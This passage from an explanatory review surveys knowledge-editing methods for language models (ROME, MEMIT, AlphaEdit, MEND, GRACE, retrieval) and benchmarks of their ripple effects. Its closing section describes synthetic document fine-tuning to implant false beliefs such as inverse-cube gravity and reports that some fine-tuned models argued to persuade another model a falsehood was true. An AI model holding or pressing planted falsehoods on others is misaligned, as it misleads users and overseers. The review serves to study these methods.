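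Real layers have far more room, but it is still limited. Fang and colleagues compute keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and look for directions that these keys don't use. Almost no direction is completely unused, so they count a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the keys use it, is below 0.01. This makes the protection approximate. The full method also penalises large changes and changes to facts from earlier edits, so, unlike the simplified version above, it may not reach the new value exactly.

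Suresh and Hariharan (2026) tested these limits in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They confirmed the original results for efficacy, the share of edits after which the network gives the new answer. On Llama 3 8B, efficacy was about 99% after 2,000 edits but 49% after 5,000, roughly what a random choice between the old and new answers would give. They suggest that the unused directions may have filled up. However, another model, GPT-J, fell to 48% after 5,000 edits and was back at 98% after 10,000. They can't explain this, so the exact breaking point is uncertain. The method also worked badly on Google's Gemma 2, perhaps because that model rescales the output of each MLP layer before using it, which the algebra doesn't account for.

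### Similarity is not consequence

The share s depends only on the keys and on C, so the formula does not include what follows from the new fact. In the previous section's family database, changing Ben's parent altered exactly the sibling relationships that depended on it. If a network stored the same records, using ROME to change Ben's parent would affect answers about Anna to the extent that her key resembled his, whether or not those answers depended on who his parent was.

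The tower raises the same problem. If it is in Paris, it is also in France and no longer belongs on a list of Seattle's sights. A question about its country uses the tower's key and so retrieves the new value, but that value was chosen only to produce the word "Paris". The network will answer "France" only if its later layers happen to derive it from the same value. A request for sights in Seattle uses the key for "Seattle", which the edit may barely affect. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

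Projection doesn't help an edit carry over to related facts. If the protected sample includes facts that should change with the edited one, the method protects them too. Protecting other facts more effectively can therefore make an edit less likely to update the ones it should.

Editing one fact does change some related outputs. After an edit that made medicine the physicist Pierre Curie's area of work, GPT-2 XL generated text saying that he had collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and was known for inventing the first vaccine. The later layers apparently processed the new value much as they would information about other doctors. The text fits the edit, but the details are made up, and someone who corrected a real error this way might introduce several new ones.

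*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), describes an even simpler failure. The researchers edited models to say that the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English. The models then tended to answer "English" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They did so even when the researchers had edited them to say that her language is not English. Liu and colleagues suspect that the edit forms a shortcut from the name to the target word that largely bypasses the words between them. This is plausible for ROME and its relatives, because "is" and "is not" come after the name and can't affect its key.

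Key similarity doesn't account for all side effects. In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) studied language models whose knowledge they controlled. They found that edits may spread further when the subject is related to many objects, and that the similarity of the relations also affects which facts change. The matrix is only one step in the calculation, and later layers can enlarge or suppress the effects of an edit.

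### Thousands of facts at once

ROME changes one fact in one layer. Its successor, MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, changes many facts together and spreads the change over several layers. For each layer it calculates

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

and adds Δ to the matrix W. The columns of K₁ are the keys of the facts to be changed. R contains the difference between each key's new value and its present one. C₀ represents the keys already in use, estimated from ordinary text and multiplied by a weight λ, typically 15,000. A larger λ protects old knowledge more strongly. MEMIT thus looks for the best compromise between new and old facts, whereas ROME insists that its one new fact come out exactly.

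In GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, causal tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first finds the vector that should leave layer 8 for each new fact. It then edits layer 3 to supply about a sixth of the required change. Because this edit affects every later layer, MEMIT measures the remaining gap before editing layer 4 to supply a fifth of it, and continues in this way until layer 8 supplies the rest. Spreading the change across several layers should do less damage than making one large change. MEMIT inserted 10,000 facts together in this way, and the model could recall most of them.

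Editing facts one after another is harder because each edit starts from weights that earlier edits have altered. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that long series of ROME or MEMIT edits first affect other facts and eventually make the model forget abruptly. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a geometric explanation. A network's vectors vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. A change of 0.05 is trivial in a direction that normally varies by 10, but it is five times the normal variation in one that varies by 0.01. Ren and colleagues claim only that even a small edit can badly distort the directions with little variation, not that those directions carry important meaning.

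A ROME edit can in principle be easier to reverse than further training, because developers who keep the matrix they added can subtract it. Later edits complicate this, because ROME calculated them with the first edit in place, and removing it will shift any later fact whose key is similar. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the rank-one change leaves a pattern in the weights, which can help identify the edited layer when there is no version history to consult.

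### Does tracing find the best place to edit?

Locate-then-edit methods rest on the assumption that a fact is best changed where the network recalls it. As evidence for this, Meng and colleagues found that, on average across many facts in GPT-2 XL, ROME worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, roughly where tracing showed the strongest effects.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether the match also holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and tried to edit it at nine layers. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. If the match held, a fact should be easier to change at layers where its trace was strong.

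Edits were not more successful where the trace was stronger. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the strength of the trace and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the strength of the trace raised this to 94.8%.

One reason for caution is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But they found much the same with reworded questions, another model, another set of facts and other editing methods, including fine-tuning of selected layers. They also tried erasing a fact instead of replacing it, and making the model more confident of it, but tracing hardly helped explain success at either task. It helped most when they trained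 the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is nearly the same task as tracing. Even then it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. Each layer adds to the same running vector, so a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. The two teams cite conflicting evidence on whether a transformer still works after its layers are swapped around. If each layer depends on receiving the right input from earlier layers, as Hase and colleagues believe, it remains puzzling that edits work at so many layers.

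This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a successful edit as proof that the fact was stored at that layer, but less of a problem for editing in practice. Hase and colleagues found that editing the same early or middle layers for every fact works better than choosing layers by each fact's own trace, and MEMIT already uses one range of layers for a whole model. Their experiments covered short English prompts and models of up to six billion weights, so larger models might behave differently.

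Later work gives partial explanations but doesn't restore the original assumption. If edits work through shortcuts from a name to a word, as Liu and colleagues suspect, they can succeed without changing whatever stored the old fact. Tracing can also mislead. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together, because restoring one layer often has little effect. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, by Guo and Guo (2026), examines models that fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Restoring ten layers at a time produced two peaks, one early and one late. The later peak was the sum of many small effects, not a second place where the model looks up facts. Restoring several layers together can't by itself explain the result for GPT-J, because that result held when Hase and colleagues varied the number of layers.

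Guo and Guo also used tracing to find out what the key contains. In these models, a name's vector already includes the wording of the question by the time the MLP layers look up the fact, so one fact has many keys. They therefore fitted the edit to many partly hidden versions of the sentence, including versions in the reverse direction. On one model, correct answers to reverse questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2%. The same method wouldn't transfer directly to an ordinary language model, where the words after a name can't affect the name's key.

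### Editors that learn to edit

Mitchell and colleagues' method, MEND, trains small additional networks to turn an ordinary fine-tuning step into a more targeted one. It doesn't depend on a theory of where the network stores facts.

Fine-tuning begins with a gradient, which says how to shift each weight to make the new answer more probable. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, that is 100 million numbers, too many for a small network to process. But for a single token the gradient is always a column times a row, δuᵀ, where u is the input to the matrix and δ says how the error depends on each output. These two lists contain only 20,000 numbers. MEND's editor network takes them in and produces altered lists, δ̃ and ũ, and the edited matrix is

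W − αδ̃ũᵀ,

where α is a step size that the editor also learns.

The editor learns from sample edits. In one of Mitchell and colleagues' examples, the edit changes the answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" to Boris Johnson. Training rewards the editor if the altered model also answers "Who is the UK PM?" correctly, and penalises it if the model's predictions for an unrelated question, about Lionel Messi's football team, have changed. The researchers choose which matrices the editor may alter, but they don't have to identify which weights hold the fact. Training took less than a day on one graphics processor, even for models with more than ten billion weights, and each later edit is fast.

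However, the editor learns to edit only one set of weights. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that MEND gradually stops working as successive edits move the model away from those weights. Training also rewards only what the sample edits test, which for MEND is how the model answers reworded and unrelated questions. Developers could also test an edit's consequences, and *PropMEND* (2025) extends MEND with the aim of spreading new knowledge to related facts.

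### Memories beside the network

Other methods leave the original weights alone and add a memory. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) introduced SERAC, which adds three components to the original model. A cache stores the edits as examples. A classifier estimates how likely each new question is to fall within the scope of each stored edit. If an edit seems relevant, a second model takes it and the question as input and answers in place of the original model. Otherwise the original model answers as before.

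*Aging with GRACE* (2022) describes GRACE, an editing method that keeps its memory inside the network. At one layer it stores a list of entries, each with a key, a new value and a radius. When an activation falls within an entry's radius, the layer passes on the stored value instead of its normal output. If a new edit is far from every entry, GRACE adds an entry. If it is near an entry with the same answer, GRACE enlarges that entry's radius. If it is near an entry with a different answer, GRACE shrinks that entry's radius and adds a new entry for the edit.

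In ROME's update the change fades gradually as keys become less similar, whereas in GRACE it stops at a boundary. The keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from the worked example are about 0.89 apart. With a radius of 0.5, the market would stay in Seattle, and with a radius of 1 it would receive the tower's new value in full. A larger radius covers more rewordings of the edited question but also more questions about something else. The boundary still depends on similarity, so it can't include a consequence of the edited fact whose key is far away.

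WISE, a later method, stores new knowledge in extra weights. Liu and colleagues object that these additions accumulate without removing outdated knowledge, so the model has to keep growing. The objection is weaker for SERAC's cache, because developers can read its entries and delete one without affecting the others. In that respect the cache is a conventional program, although the classifier that determines when to use it is a network.

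### Keeping the fact outside the network

The simplest method, which researchers call in-context editing, is to write the new fact in the prompt. If a user tells a chatbot that the Space Needle has moved to Paris and then asks which country it is in, the model can use the statement like any other text. This method changes only activations, so the effect ends when the statement is no longer in the prompt.

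To make the change last, developers can keep new facts in a database or a collection of documents. When someone asks a question, a search program finds the relevant records and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Ren and colleagues report that a simple version did better than every weight-editing method they tested. Liu and colleagues don't regard the technique as model editing, since the fact is never stored in the network.

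That is an advantage for someone who only needs correct answers, because an administrator can correct the record, or undo a correction, as easily as in the table of capitals. The model may also infer more from a fact in its prompt than from one in its weights, as with the reversal curse.

But the weights still make the old answer more likely, so the method works only if the search finds the right record and the model uses it. A question about the Space Needle will probably retrieve the new record, but a request for a sightseeing plan for a day in Seattle may not, because it doesn't mention the tower. The model could then suggest visiting the tower in Seattle.

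## Do edits to single facts carry over to what follows from them?

If a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, asking it to plan a day's sightseeing in Seattle would be a hard test of the edit. Researchers usually use easier tests. Cohen, Biran and colleagues write in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* that the standard tests measure efficacy (success on the edited prompt), locality (how far unrelated answers stay the same) and paraphrase generalisation (the share of reworded prompts that get the new answer). For example, "The Space Needle is in the city of" might be reworded as "Which city has the Space Needle?"

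Many researchers count an edit as effective if it makes the new answer more probable than the old one. An edit from "Seattle" to "Paris" would pass if the model gave "Paris" a probability of 3% and "Seattle" 2%, although the model would probably write something else. Liu and colleagues also counted how often a model actually wrote the new answer. By this stricter measure, MEMIT's efficacy on Llama 3 8B for one set of facts was 77.5% rather than 94.6%.

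All three measures leave out ripple effects. A model could score 100% on each of them and still give the United States as the Space Needle's country. They also don't include any question about the edited fact for which the new answer would be wrong, such as "Which city is the Space Needle not in?"

### RippleEdits

If an edit teaches a model that Jack Depp is the son of the actor Johnny Depp, the model should also say that Jack is the brother of Lily-Rose Depp, Johnny's daughter. Cohen and colleagues built a test called RippleEdits to check for such consequences. They describe it as containing 5,000 edits, though their breakdown adds up to 4,000. In that breakdown, half the edits are true statements that were new to the public database Wikidata. The rest are false, and half of those are about people and things with popular Wikipedia pages. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions.

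To find the right answers, the researchers wrote rules by hand, for example that the children of someone's mother are that person's siblings, and applied them to Wikidata. The answers therefore come from a small symbolic system, much like the family database described earlier, and RippleEdits measures how far an edited network falls short of it.

The questions fall into six types. The table illustrates them with an edit that gives the singer Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The scores are for the first LLaMA model, with seven billion weights, after false edits about popular subjects. One column shows scores for ROME, and the other for a prompt that begins "Imagine that" and states the new fact, with no change to the weights.

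| Type of question | Example | ROME | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Who is Nicholas's brother? | 22.0% | 57.2% |
| A further fact about the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's brother? | 37.4% | 85.1% |
| A route to the edited subject | Who is the brother of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 16.2% | 67.6% |
| Another name for the subject | Who is the brother of Prince Roger Nelson? | 100% | 100% |
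| Other answers that remain true | Is Tyka Nelson still his sister? | 100% | 100% |
| Other facts about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | 20.6% | 78.0% |

The models scored low even though they knew the facts they needed. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked. Before asking about someone's new siblings, for instance, they also checked that the model could name the new parent's children. ROME's score in the last row is perhaps the most worrying, because it means that after an edit to one fact about a famous subject, the model usually gave wrong answers when the researchers asked about other facts on that subject. In a database, those facts are in other cells, so overwriting one cell doesn't change them.

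The prompt did best overall, beating ROME by 29 points on LLaMA and by 12 on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, when averaged over the three groups of edits. ROME was slightly ahead on GPT-NeoX for recent facts (71.4% against 69.9%). The large gap on LLaMA shows that the model can often work out a consequence when the new fact is in its prompt, but can't use the fact in the same way when it is edited into the weights. The reversal curse showed a similar gap between facts in a prompt and facts in the weights.

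Edits to facts about popular subjects carried over less often. On GPT-J, ROME got 53.8% of logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because more facts depend on a popular subject. Moving Rome to France, for example, would also move the Colosseum and change the city's language. A database with rules works out each answer when someone asks for it, so the number of dependent facts doesn't affect its accuracy.

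The two kinds of system also fail differently. A database with an out-of-date column gives the old answer, so an administrator who knows that answer can search for it. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 questions that LLaMA got wrong after ROME edits. The model gave the old answer to only 20.5%, avoided answering 45% with phrases such as "a mystery", and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer to the other 34.5%.

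RippleEdits tests only facts within two steps of the edit, so it would miss damage further away. Its results may also understate how well current models do. Among models with 345 million to 20 billion weights, the larger ones handled the consequences of ROME edits better. Nobody knows whether that trend continues in the much larger models that companies now sell.

### Questions with several steps

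Zexuan Zhong and colleagues released a related test, MQuAKE, in 2023. It asks multi-hop questions, which a model can answer only by combining several facts. After the Space Needle edit, one might be "Who is the president of the country where the Space Needle stands?" The model has to connect the tower to Paris, Paris to France, and France to its president. ROME's update doesn't guarantee the step from Paris to France, as the previous section explained.

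One explanation for failures on such questions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to Mengqi Zhang and colleagues, is that edited models overfit. The link between the subject and the new answer becomes so strong that the model gives that answer even when the question asks for something further along the chain. For example, it would answer "Paris" when asked for the president.

### Gradient similarity

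A study of two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, found a measure that partly predicts which related facts will change. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024), Qin, Zhang and colleagues calculated a gradient for each fact, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of the fact's answer. They then compared the gradients of two facts:

similarity = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|).

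Here g₁ and g₂ are the two gradients, and |g₁| and |g₂| are their lengths. If the gradients are (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If the second is (4, −3), the similarity is 0.

We can expect a connection because moving the weights a small distance ε along g₁ changes the probability of the second answer by about ε(g₁ · g₂). A step that makes the first answer more probable also makes the second more probable if their similarity is 0.96, but has almost no effect on the second if it is 0. This reasoning is only a rough guide for ROME and MEMIT, which don't simply follow the gradient.

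Qin and colleagues used questions from RippleEdits to test whether edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B carry over better when the edited fact and a related fact have similar gradients. The more similar the gradients were, the more successfully the related fact tended to change, with a correlation as high as 0.85. They found no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same. They say they haven't shown that similar gradients cause edits to carry over.

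They then studied three kinds of failure. In their example, an edit makes the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria.

- Asked which language he speaks, the model may answer "Syria" when it should say "Arabic". The gradient for the wrong answer resembled that of the edited fact more closely than the gradient for the right answer did.
- Asked to complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", the model also answers "Syria". Gradients for a statement and its negation were very similar.
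- An edit in English often failed to change the answer in Chinese, or the reverse. In Baichuan, a model trained on both languages, the gradients for the same fact in the two languages had a similarity near zero.

Qin and colleagues associate all these failures with low gradient similarity, but in their results for negation the similarity was high, so the new answer spread to a sentence where it was wrong. Gradient similarity therefore seems to predict where an edit will spread, but not where it should. The keys that ROME uses have the same problem, as described in the previous section.

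The result for Chinese and English is surprising because researchers have found features that respond to the same thing in several languages. Those features came from other models, but the comparison suggests that a network may recognise DiCaprio in both languages and still retrieve his citizenship differently in each. A database can avoid this problem by storing Syria once, under an identity number, and keeping its names in each language in a separate table, so that one correction changes the answer in every language.

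### Negation and true-or-false questions

The example of Danielle Darrieux's mother language in the previous section comes from a larger test of negation. Liu and colleagues used nine editing methods, four sets of facts and two models. They made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 and then checked how often the model wrote the new answer after the edited prompt, and after the same prompt with "is" changed to "is not". They also asked it to judge whether a statement of the new fact was true. These are the results for MEMIT on Llama 3 8B:

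| Set of facts | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" | Judged the new fact true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 64.6% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 64.4% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 32.8% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 60.9% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that every method collapses on every set. They write that errors on negated prompts are usually higher for Wiki-CounterFact than for the other sets, although their table shows far lower errors for it. But the 6.2% error rate doesn't show that the model understood the negation. When the researchers compared only the probabilities of the new and old answers, the new one was more probable after 80.3% of the negated prompts in this set. In most cases the model apparently wrote neither answer.

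More seriously, the study gives no results for unedited models on the negated prompts. An unedited model might correctly complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English", or it might handle negation badly and write "French", her real language. If it wrote "French", the edited model would be making the same mistake with its new fact as with its old ones, and editing wouldn't be the cause.

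The reverse experiment largely avoids this objection. The researchers edited models with the negated sentences and then used the prompts without "not". A model would still output "French" whether it had ignored the edit or understood it. But after MEMIT edits, Llama 3 8B output the answer the edit had ruled out for 81.5% of the prompts in Multi-CounterFact and 43.6% in Wiki-CounterFact. This is much better evidence for the suspected shortcut from a name to a word.

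The true-or-false results also suggest that the new answer depends on the form of the question. The contrast was greater still on the other model, Qwen2.5 7B. After MEMIT edits to Multi-CounterFact, it wrote the new answer 93.4% of the time but judged the new fact true only 37.3% of the time. The true-or-false scores are probably somewhat too low, because the researchers left out statements the model had called true both before and after the edit but kept those it had called true before and false afterwards. On Qwen, the EMMET method even did better on true-or-false questions than on the edited prompts for two of the four sets of facts.

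A database can't produce this kind of contradiction. A program that looks up Darrieux's language and one that checks whether that language is English both read the same cell, and "not" always has the same effect in a query.

### QAEdit and realistic conditions

Most of these tests use false facts, which are convenient but unlike the mistakes a developer would want to correct. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a test called QAEdit from 19,249 ordinary quiz and search questions with known answers. They edited models to correct their wrong answers, one at a time. Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%, but on Llama 2 7B, six methods corrected an average of 38.5% of the wrong answers.

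The new questions were not the main reason for the drop. On zsRE, one of the standard sets, average efficacy also fell from 95.6% to 43.8% when the researchers tested the models under realistic conditions. They identified four ways in which the usual tests make editing look better than it is:

- The test prompt is identical to the edited prompt, with no instructions or other text before it.
- The test corrects the model as it writes, a practice called teacher forcing. Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model follows "Wilhelm" with "Wien". The test replaces "Wien" with "Conrad" before it asks for the next word.
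- The test cuts off the output at the length of the right answer, so nobody sees what the model would have written next.
- An answer can earn partial credit for each token that matches.

Yang and colleagues had another language model judge Llama 3 8B's answers after MEMIT edits. It judged 88.6% correct when the answers were cut off at the length of the correct answer, but only 46.1% when the model could continue until it stopped by itself. Some edited models repeated Röntgen's name over and over. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one gave the answer from the edit, "April 1st", and then added that this "ends at noon on April 2nd".

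Scores varied widely around the 38.5% average. GRACE scored 1.2%, ROME 58.5% and FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, 61.1%. On Llama 3 8B, ROME reached 69.1%. A developer using a good method could therefore expect a single edit to work more often than not, but would still have to check it.

After an administrator corrects a row in a database, every query for that row is certain to return the new value, but the query has to be in the database's own language. If a user asks in ordinary English, another program has to turn the question into a query, and it may get this wrong. A neural network accepts a question in any wording, but after an edit there is no guarantee that it will answer with the new fact, whatever the wording.

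### Old answers that return

When an administrator overwrites a cell in a table, any remaining copies of the old value are in known places, such as the version history. An edited network, however, can still contain the old fact. In 2025, Jiakuan Xie and colleagues described "superficial editing", in which an edited model gives the new answer to ordinary questions but returns to the old one for prompts worded in a particular way.

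Models that write out their reasoning may return to an old answer without any such prompt. Ren and colleagues found that an edit could make a reasoning model produce the right next word, but the model often went back to the outdated fact as it reasoned. It sometimes made up a plausible explanation to reconcile the old fact with the new one.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested directly whether old facts survive ROME and MEMIT edits. Suppose an edit makes a model say that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. If W′ is the edited matrix, the researchers replace it with

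W′ ⊙ K,

where K is a mask of zeros and ones with the same shape as the matrix, and ⊙ multiplies the two number by number. A 1 keeps a weight and a 0 removes it.

They trained one mask on 3,000 different edits to restore the old answers, remove few weights and otherwise keep the model's predictions close to the original ones. They then applied it to 1,700 edits not used in training. Before masking, the edited models had preferred the old answer in at most 7.2% of cases. With the mask, they preferred it in 68–82% of the unseen cases, depending on the model and the editing method. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the figure was 82% after the mask removed 10% of the weights in the edited layer.

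The result for unseen edits matters because a mask trained on other facts could hardly contain the information that Curie discovered radium, so that information must have survived the edit somewhere in the network. Recovery was only partial, since the most probable word matched the original model's in 60–78% of the unseen cases. The unseen edits also involved the same ten kinds of relation as the training edits.

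Holmov and colleagues argue that the edits suppress old facts rather than overwrite them. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited layer's contribution to the answer about 35 times as large as normal. Later attention layers then copied so much of this signal that it outweighed the old fact, while later MLP layers behaved much as before. The edited model gave its new answers an average probability of 0.87, whereas the original model had given the old answers only 0.045.

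To test whether edits need this mechanism, the researchers kept the mask in place while they ran ROME. Its success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so most edits depended on the weights that the mask removed. The study covered only ROME and MEMIT, so AlphaEdit and MEND may work differently.

Holmov and colleagues think suppression explains why edits have so few of the right ripple effects. That is plausible, since a network answering a related question might retrieve the old fact by a route on which the new signal is weak. But they haven't tested this explanation, because they measured recovery on the edited prompts and not on related questions.

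### Damage from many edits

Developers would rarely want to correct just one fact. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 corrections from QAEdit one after another and then tested the models under realistic conditions. Averaged across six editing methods, the models answered 9.3% of the corrected questions correctly. FT-M accounted for most of that, with 40.5% correct, while ROME and MEMIT never exceeded 0.2%. On average, only about 21% of the answers to unrelated questions were preserved. GRACE preserved all of them, but only about 2% of its corrections worked.

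Part of the problem is that later edits damage earlier ones. When the researchers used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches, the first batch initially worked well, but its success rate dropped sharply as they added the others. The later batches were less successful even when first added. On Llama 3 8B, MEMIT did better when it made all its edits together, but with 1,000 edits neither MEMIT nor FT-M reached 30% on that model at any batch size.

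Even one edit can harm a model's general ability, though the damage depends heavily on the method and the model. Researchers measure the damage with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. Holmov and colleagues found that single ROME edits raised the perplexity of GPT-2 XL from 17.8 to an average of 44.5, and in extreme cases to more than a million. But ROME barely changed the perplexity of Llama 3.2 (9.46 to 9.59), and 1,000 simultaneous MEMIT edits barely changed that of GPT-2 XL (17.8 to 17.9).

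Ren and colleagues tested how a series of edits affects reasoning by editing a version of DeepSeek-R1 with eight billion weights and giving it mathematics problems. After ten edits, its average accuracy had fallen by 2.74 percentage points with ROME and by 8.37 with a related method, RECT. After 100 edits, it was close to zero with both. With MEND, it was zero after ten edits. But with AlphaEdit, the model reasoned about as well after 100 edits as before, and slightly better on some tests.

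AlphaEdit was much less successful at integrating the new facts. The table shows the same model's scores on questions from zsRE after a series of edits. "Consequences" includes other names for the subject, reversed relations and further reasoning. SCR finds the relevant facts in a collection of texts without changing the weights.

| Method | Edited questions | Reworded questions | Unrelated questions | Consequences |
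|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 3.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| ROME | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0% | 35.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| SCR | 90.0% | 90.0% | 15.5% | 45.3% |

The column for unrelated questions apparently shows how many answers were correct, not how many stayed the same, since the unedited model scores only 15.5%. AlphaEdit's score of about 8% therefore means that the model kept about half of its original accuracy. The last column is worse for AlphaEdit, since its 7.6% is barely above the unedited model's score. This fits the concern in the previous section that protecting other knowledge more strongly may also protect the facts that ought to change.

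AlphaEdit's resilience may come from that same protection. In the theory from Ren and colleagues described in the previous section, edits distort directions in which a network's activations normally vary very little. They found that greater distortion correlated with lower success on the edited questions for MEMIT (−0.96) and ROME (−0.86), but found no significant relationship for AlphaEdit. The reproducibility study in the previous section showed that AlphaEdit's resilience has limits.

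By contrast, the thousandth correction to a database is as safe as the first. Repeated rule changes do make conventional programs harder to maintain, as DEC found with XCON, but XCON kept working through thousands of them. Some of these networks could no longer do mathematics after 100 edits.

### Ways to carry the consequences over

Some researchers have tried to make edits spread correctly. ChainEdit, which Zilu Dong and colleagues published in 2025, uses logical rules to guide a chain of updates from one edited fact to others. The method resembles a truth maintenance system in that explicit rules determine what has to change.

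The approach has two drawbacks. People or programs have to supply the rules, as they do for a database, and each consequence may need its own edit. If developers corrected 50 facts with 20 consequences each, the network would need 1,000 further edits. Most of the methods that Yang and colleagues tested failed after that many edits, so ChainEdit needs an underlying method that still works after a long series of them.

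Other researchers focus on how edits fail. In 2025, Haewon Park and colleagues proposed "context-robust" editing, which aims to make a new answer hold across contexts. MEMIT-LTI, by Mengqi Zhang and colleagues, is meant to reduce overfitting on multi-hop questions. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Multi-CounterFact, it gave the new answer after 66.9% of negated prompts, only slightly better than MEMIT's 69.4% (a lower rate is better here), and it did worse on true-or-false questions (54.4% against 64.6%). Reducing overfitting on one kind of question evidently doesn't mean that the model has connected the new fact with everything else it has learned.

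Retrieval did better than the weight edits, as the previous section noted, but it slows answers because the system has to search its collection and the model has to read a longer prompt. Editing existing weights adds no delay. With retrieval, the network also still has to infer what follows from the fact. In the test above, SCR answered 90% of questions about the facts but only 45.3% of questions about their consequences.

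## Does further training change beliefs and behaviour more thoroughly?

In synthetic document fine-tuning, developers have a language model write thousands of documents as if a chosen claim were true, then fine-tune another model on them. This imitates how people learn of a change, which is rarely from a single sentence. If the Space Needle really moved to Paris, people would read about it in news reports, guidebooks and complaints about the cost, which would connect the move with other things.

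### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, describe the procedure and test it against other methods. One of their false claims is that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To make a model accept a claim like this, they take these steps:

1. They write a "universe context", which describes in several paragraphs a world where the claim is true and includes reasons for it and consequences of it.
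2. A language model lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, and thinks of particular documents of each type.
3. It writes the documents, criticises them and revises them.
4. The researchers put a short marker in front of each document and mix 40,000 of them with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
5. They train the model to predict the next token of this text, as in pretraining, but don't train it to predict the marker.

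The universe context specifies details that a one-sentence edit leaves open, such as whether a year would still last 365 days if gravity weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square. The marker and the web pages make the model less likely to bring up the new claim when asked about something else.

A model trained on paraphrases of the universe context repeated the claim about as readily as one trained on varied documents, but used it much less in related tasks. Attributing the claim to recognisable people and institutions made little difference to how well models accepted it, although a careful human reader would want to know who was making it.

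The documents for one claim contain about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate with Claude 3.5 Haiku, whereas a database administrator could make the same correction with one command.

### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" for how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in pretraining. They measured it for 24 false facts in four classes of plausibility:

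| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

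They implanted each fact in Llama 3.3 70B in three ways: synthetic document fine-tuning, the most convincing of 20 prompts, and AlphaEdit, the projection method described earlier.

The first tests measured generality, meaning whether a model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. After learning about the cakes, a model might have to write code for a smart oven or suggest safety rules for a commercial bakery. It also had to make Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a few plausible assumptions. For instance, a bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Both the prompted and the fine-tuned models usually reasoned from the false fact, though less often when it was egregious. AlphaEdit largely failed, and giving it more rewordings of each fact didn't help.

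The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it links one subject to one object, so the researchers had to cut each universe context into short sentences for it. "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but a sentence long enough to do so makes the edit less precise. The result therefore shows that AlphaEdit is bad at implanting a detailed story, which its designers never claimed it could do.

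The researchers tested how firmly prompted and fine-tuned models held a false fact. They told each model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave the fact up, but fine-tuned models mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade the second model that it was true. A model told to pretend also did well on direct questions but badly when asked to scrutinise its answers, so the fine-tuned models were probably doing more than pretending.

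Letting a fine-tuned reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, write up to 1,200 tokens before responding seldom changed its answer. In one case, it wrote that people commonly recommend 350°F but still answered 450°F.

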